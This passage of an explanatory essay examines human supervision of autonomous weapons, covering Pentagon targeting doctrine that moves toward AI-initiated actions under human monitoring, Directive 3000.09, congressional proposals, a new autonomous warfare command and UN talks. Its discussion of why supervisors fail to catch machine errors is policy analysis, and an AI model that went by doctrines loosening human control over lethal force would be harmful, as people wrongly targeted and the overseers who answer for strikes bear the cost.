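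The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December, and Oliverio still described the 2023 requirements as current on 16 September. But a revision might exist without being public, because the Pentagon had quietly changed a related document that spring.

That document is the doctrine on how American forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, describes changes that officials approved in April without announcing them. According to the doctrine, systems in which a human initiates actions will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

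That would move supervisors from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The doctrine presents this as a future possibility, not an instruction, and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also says the change needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them.

Trump's memorandum is less specific about people than about machines. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system that its supervisor can correct only after a strike might satisfy that definition. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on AI and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use.

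Some members of Congress want the law to require human judgment. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive uses but does not define. It would also require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by October, according to *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* in War on the Rocks.

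### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is building an organisation to field these weapons faster. On 30 September 2026, Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the command as a response to slow military purchasing. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

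The command needs authorisation from Congress, where support looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The memo Vincent obtained says the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

A new command doesn't in itself loosen human control, because Directive 3000.09 binds every combatant commander. In the memo, the command's mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly, with no mention of supervision. The memo also orders guidance to the services on career fields for robotics, which could help supervisors by keeping operators in their jobs long enough to become expert, as Hawley recommended.

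Britain may also be reconsidering whether a person must choose each target, though the public evidence is thin. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, an article on the Russian regional news site 72news.ru, mentions in one line a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war. This would be a significant change if ministers adopted it, but the line gives no conditions or types of weapon.

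The AI company Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over weapons without human control. According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon said in June that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

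### The UN drafts

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In a draft text of May 2025, the convention's expert group asks states to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias. The American directive covers unintended bias in AI but doesn't mention automation bias.

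The draft is a step towards measuring supervision, because an army can detect the bias only by looking for errors that its operators let through. But the word "or" would allow a state to claim that it mitigates the bias just by adding a warning to a training course, without checking whether operators catch more errors afterwards.

Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control". The term has no settled definition, and "meaningful" is hardly more exact than "appropriate". The important change is from "judgment" to "control". A commander can exercise judgment once and then release the weapon, whereas control suggests that people can still affect what it does, or at least predict it closely. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer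 robots'?*, 2026).

The expert group reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether the agreement should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed negotiating a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so one objection could block the negotiations.

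The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia prolonged the talks to obstruct tighter limits. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, although its forces have more reason than most militaries to want weapons that work without a pilot.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend its legal form, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted that states had not begun negotiating such a treaty. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

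### Restrict the weapons

The ICRC's proposal doesn't rest only on failures of supervision, but those failures provide one of the main arguments for restrictions:

1. To catch a machine's error, a supervisor needs time, information, attention and authority.
2. War often takes away at least one of these.
3. Training and better design can't reliably restore it.
4. Some of the errors that get through will kill people whom the force had no right to attack.
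5. States should therefore ban or restrict weapons that depend on a supervisor for their safety.

Jamming in Ukraine and the minute before the Tornado shootdown are good evidence for the second premise. The third premise is more doubtful, though Hawley, after decades of work on Patriot, came close to accepting it.

The strongest objection is that the argument lacks a comparison between the weapon's mistakes and those people would make without it. Unreliable supervision is a reason not to count on the supervisor, but the weapon might still make fewer mistakes. People made the decisive errors on the Vincennes, while the computer had the right altitude. A ban that covered automatic missile defence would also leave soldiers and civilians exposed to attacks that no one can stop by hand.

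This objection is strong against a general ban but much weaker against the ICRC's narrower one. Missile defence has made errors, but it also has a record of successful interceptions. No comparable public record shows that machines are better than soldiers at deciding which people to attack.

### Train the people and improve the design

Directive 3000.09 rests on the view that supervision fails for particular reasons, such as a confusing mode or poor training, and that armed forces can correct these before they field a weapon. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the coming revision because he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons. Oliverio reports that Joe Chapa, at the September hearing on military AI, called for more AI education across the force and special training for people who work on targeting.

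The Patriot inquiries strongly support the first premise. There is also some evidence for the second, since practice at checking targets reduced aircrew's errors. The argument is weakest in its further assumption that the organisation will do this work when it is in a hurry.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their projects' requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three of those posts by February.

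Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines also come from a memo with less force than the directive, and most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow them. Still, the survey shows why it may be a mistake to trust the military's interest in reliability. Commanders want weapons that hit the enemy, but they have less reason to spend money on finding out how often a supervisor fails to notice a wrong target, especially when their superiors reward speed.

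### Decide before launch

A third view abandons last-second supervision and places human control with the commander who sends the weapon. Its supporters speak of "meaningful human command" or of employment principles, which are rules about where, when and against what a force may use a weapon. They reason that people judge best when they have time and information, which they are more likely to have before launch. If the commander sets clear limits and the machine keeps to them, the attack still carries out a human decision.

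The directive already includes part of this idea, because it requires a weapon to stay within the intended time and area. As the drones in Ukraine show, such limits are also the only control left once the link is lost.

The main objection is that a commander can be said to have decided on an attack only if the limits make it reasonably clear what the weapon will hit. A News explains that with many autonomous weapons, the user may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. The rule that a weapon must stop or consult its operator when it can't meet the commander's intentions doesn't fully solve this, because the weapon has to detect the problem first. For example, software that recognises trucks may be unable to detect that a truck is now full of evacuees.

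Loose limits make the problem worse. A commander who authorises attacks on any truck in a district for a whole day has taken responsibility for the attacks without judging any individual target. Command before launch would amount to more than taking responsibility only if the rules limited the area, the duration and the number of attacks that one decision can cover. Directive 3000.09 leaves all three to the commander's intentions.
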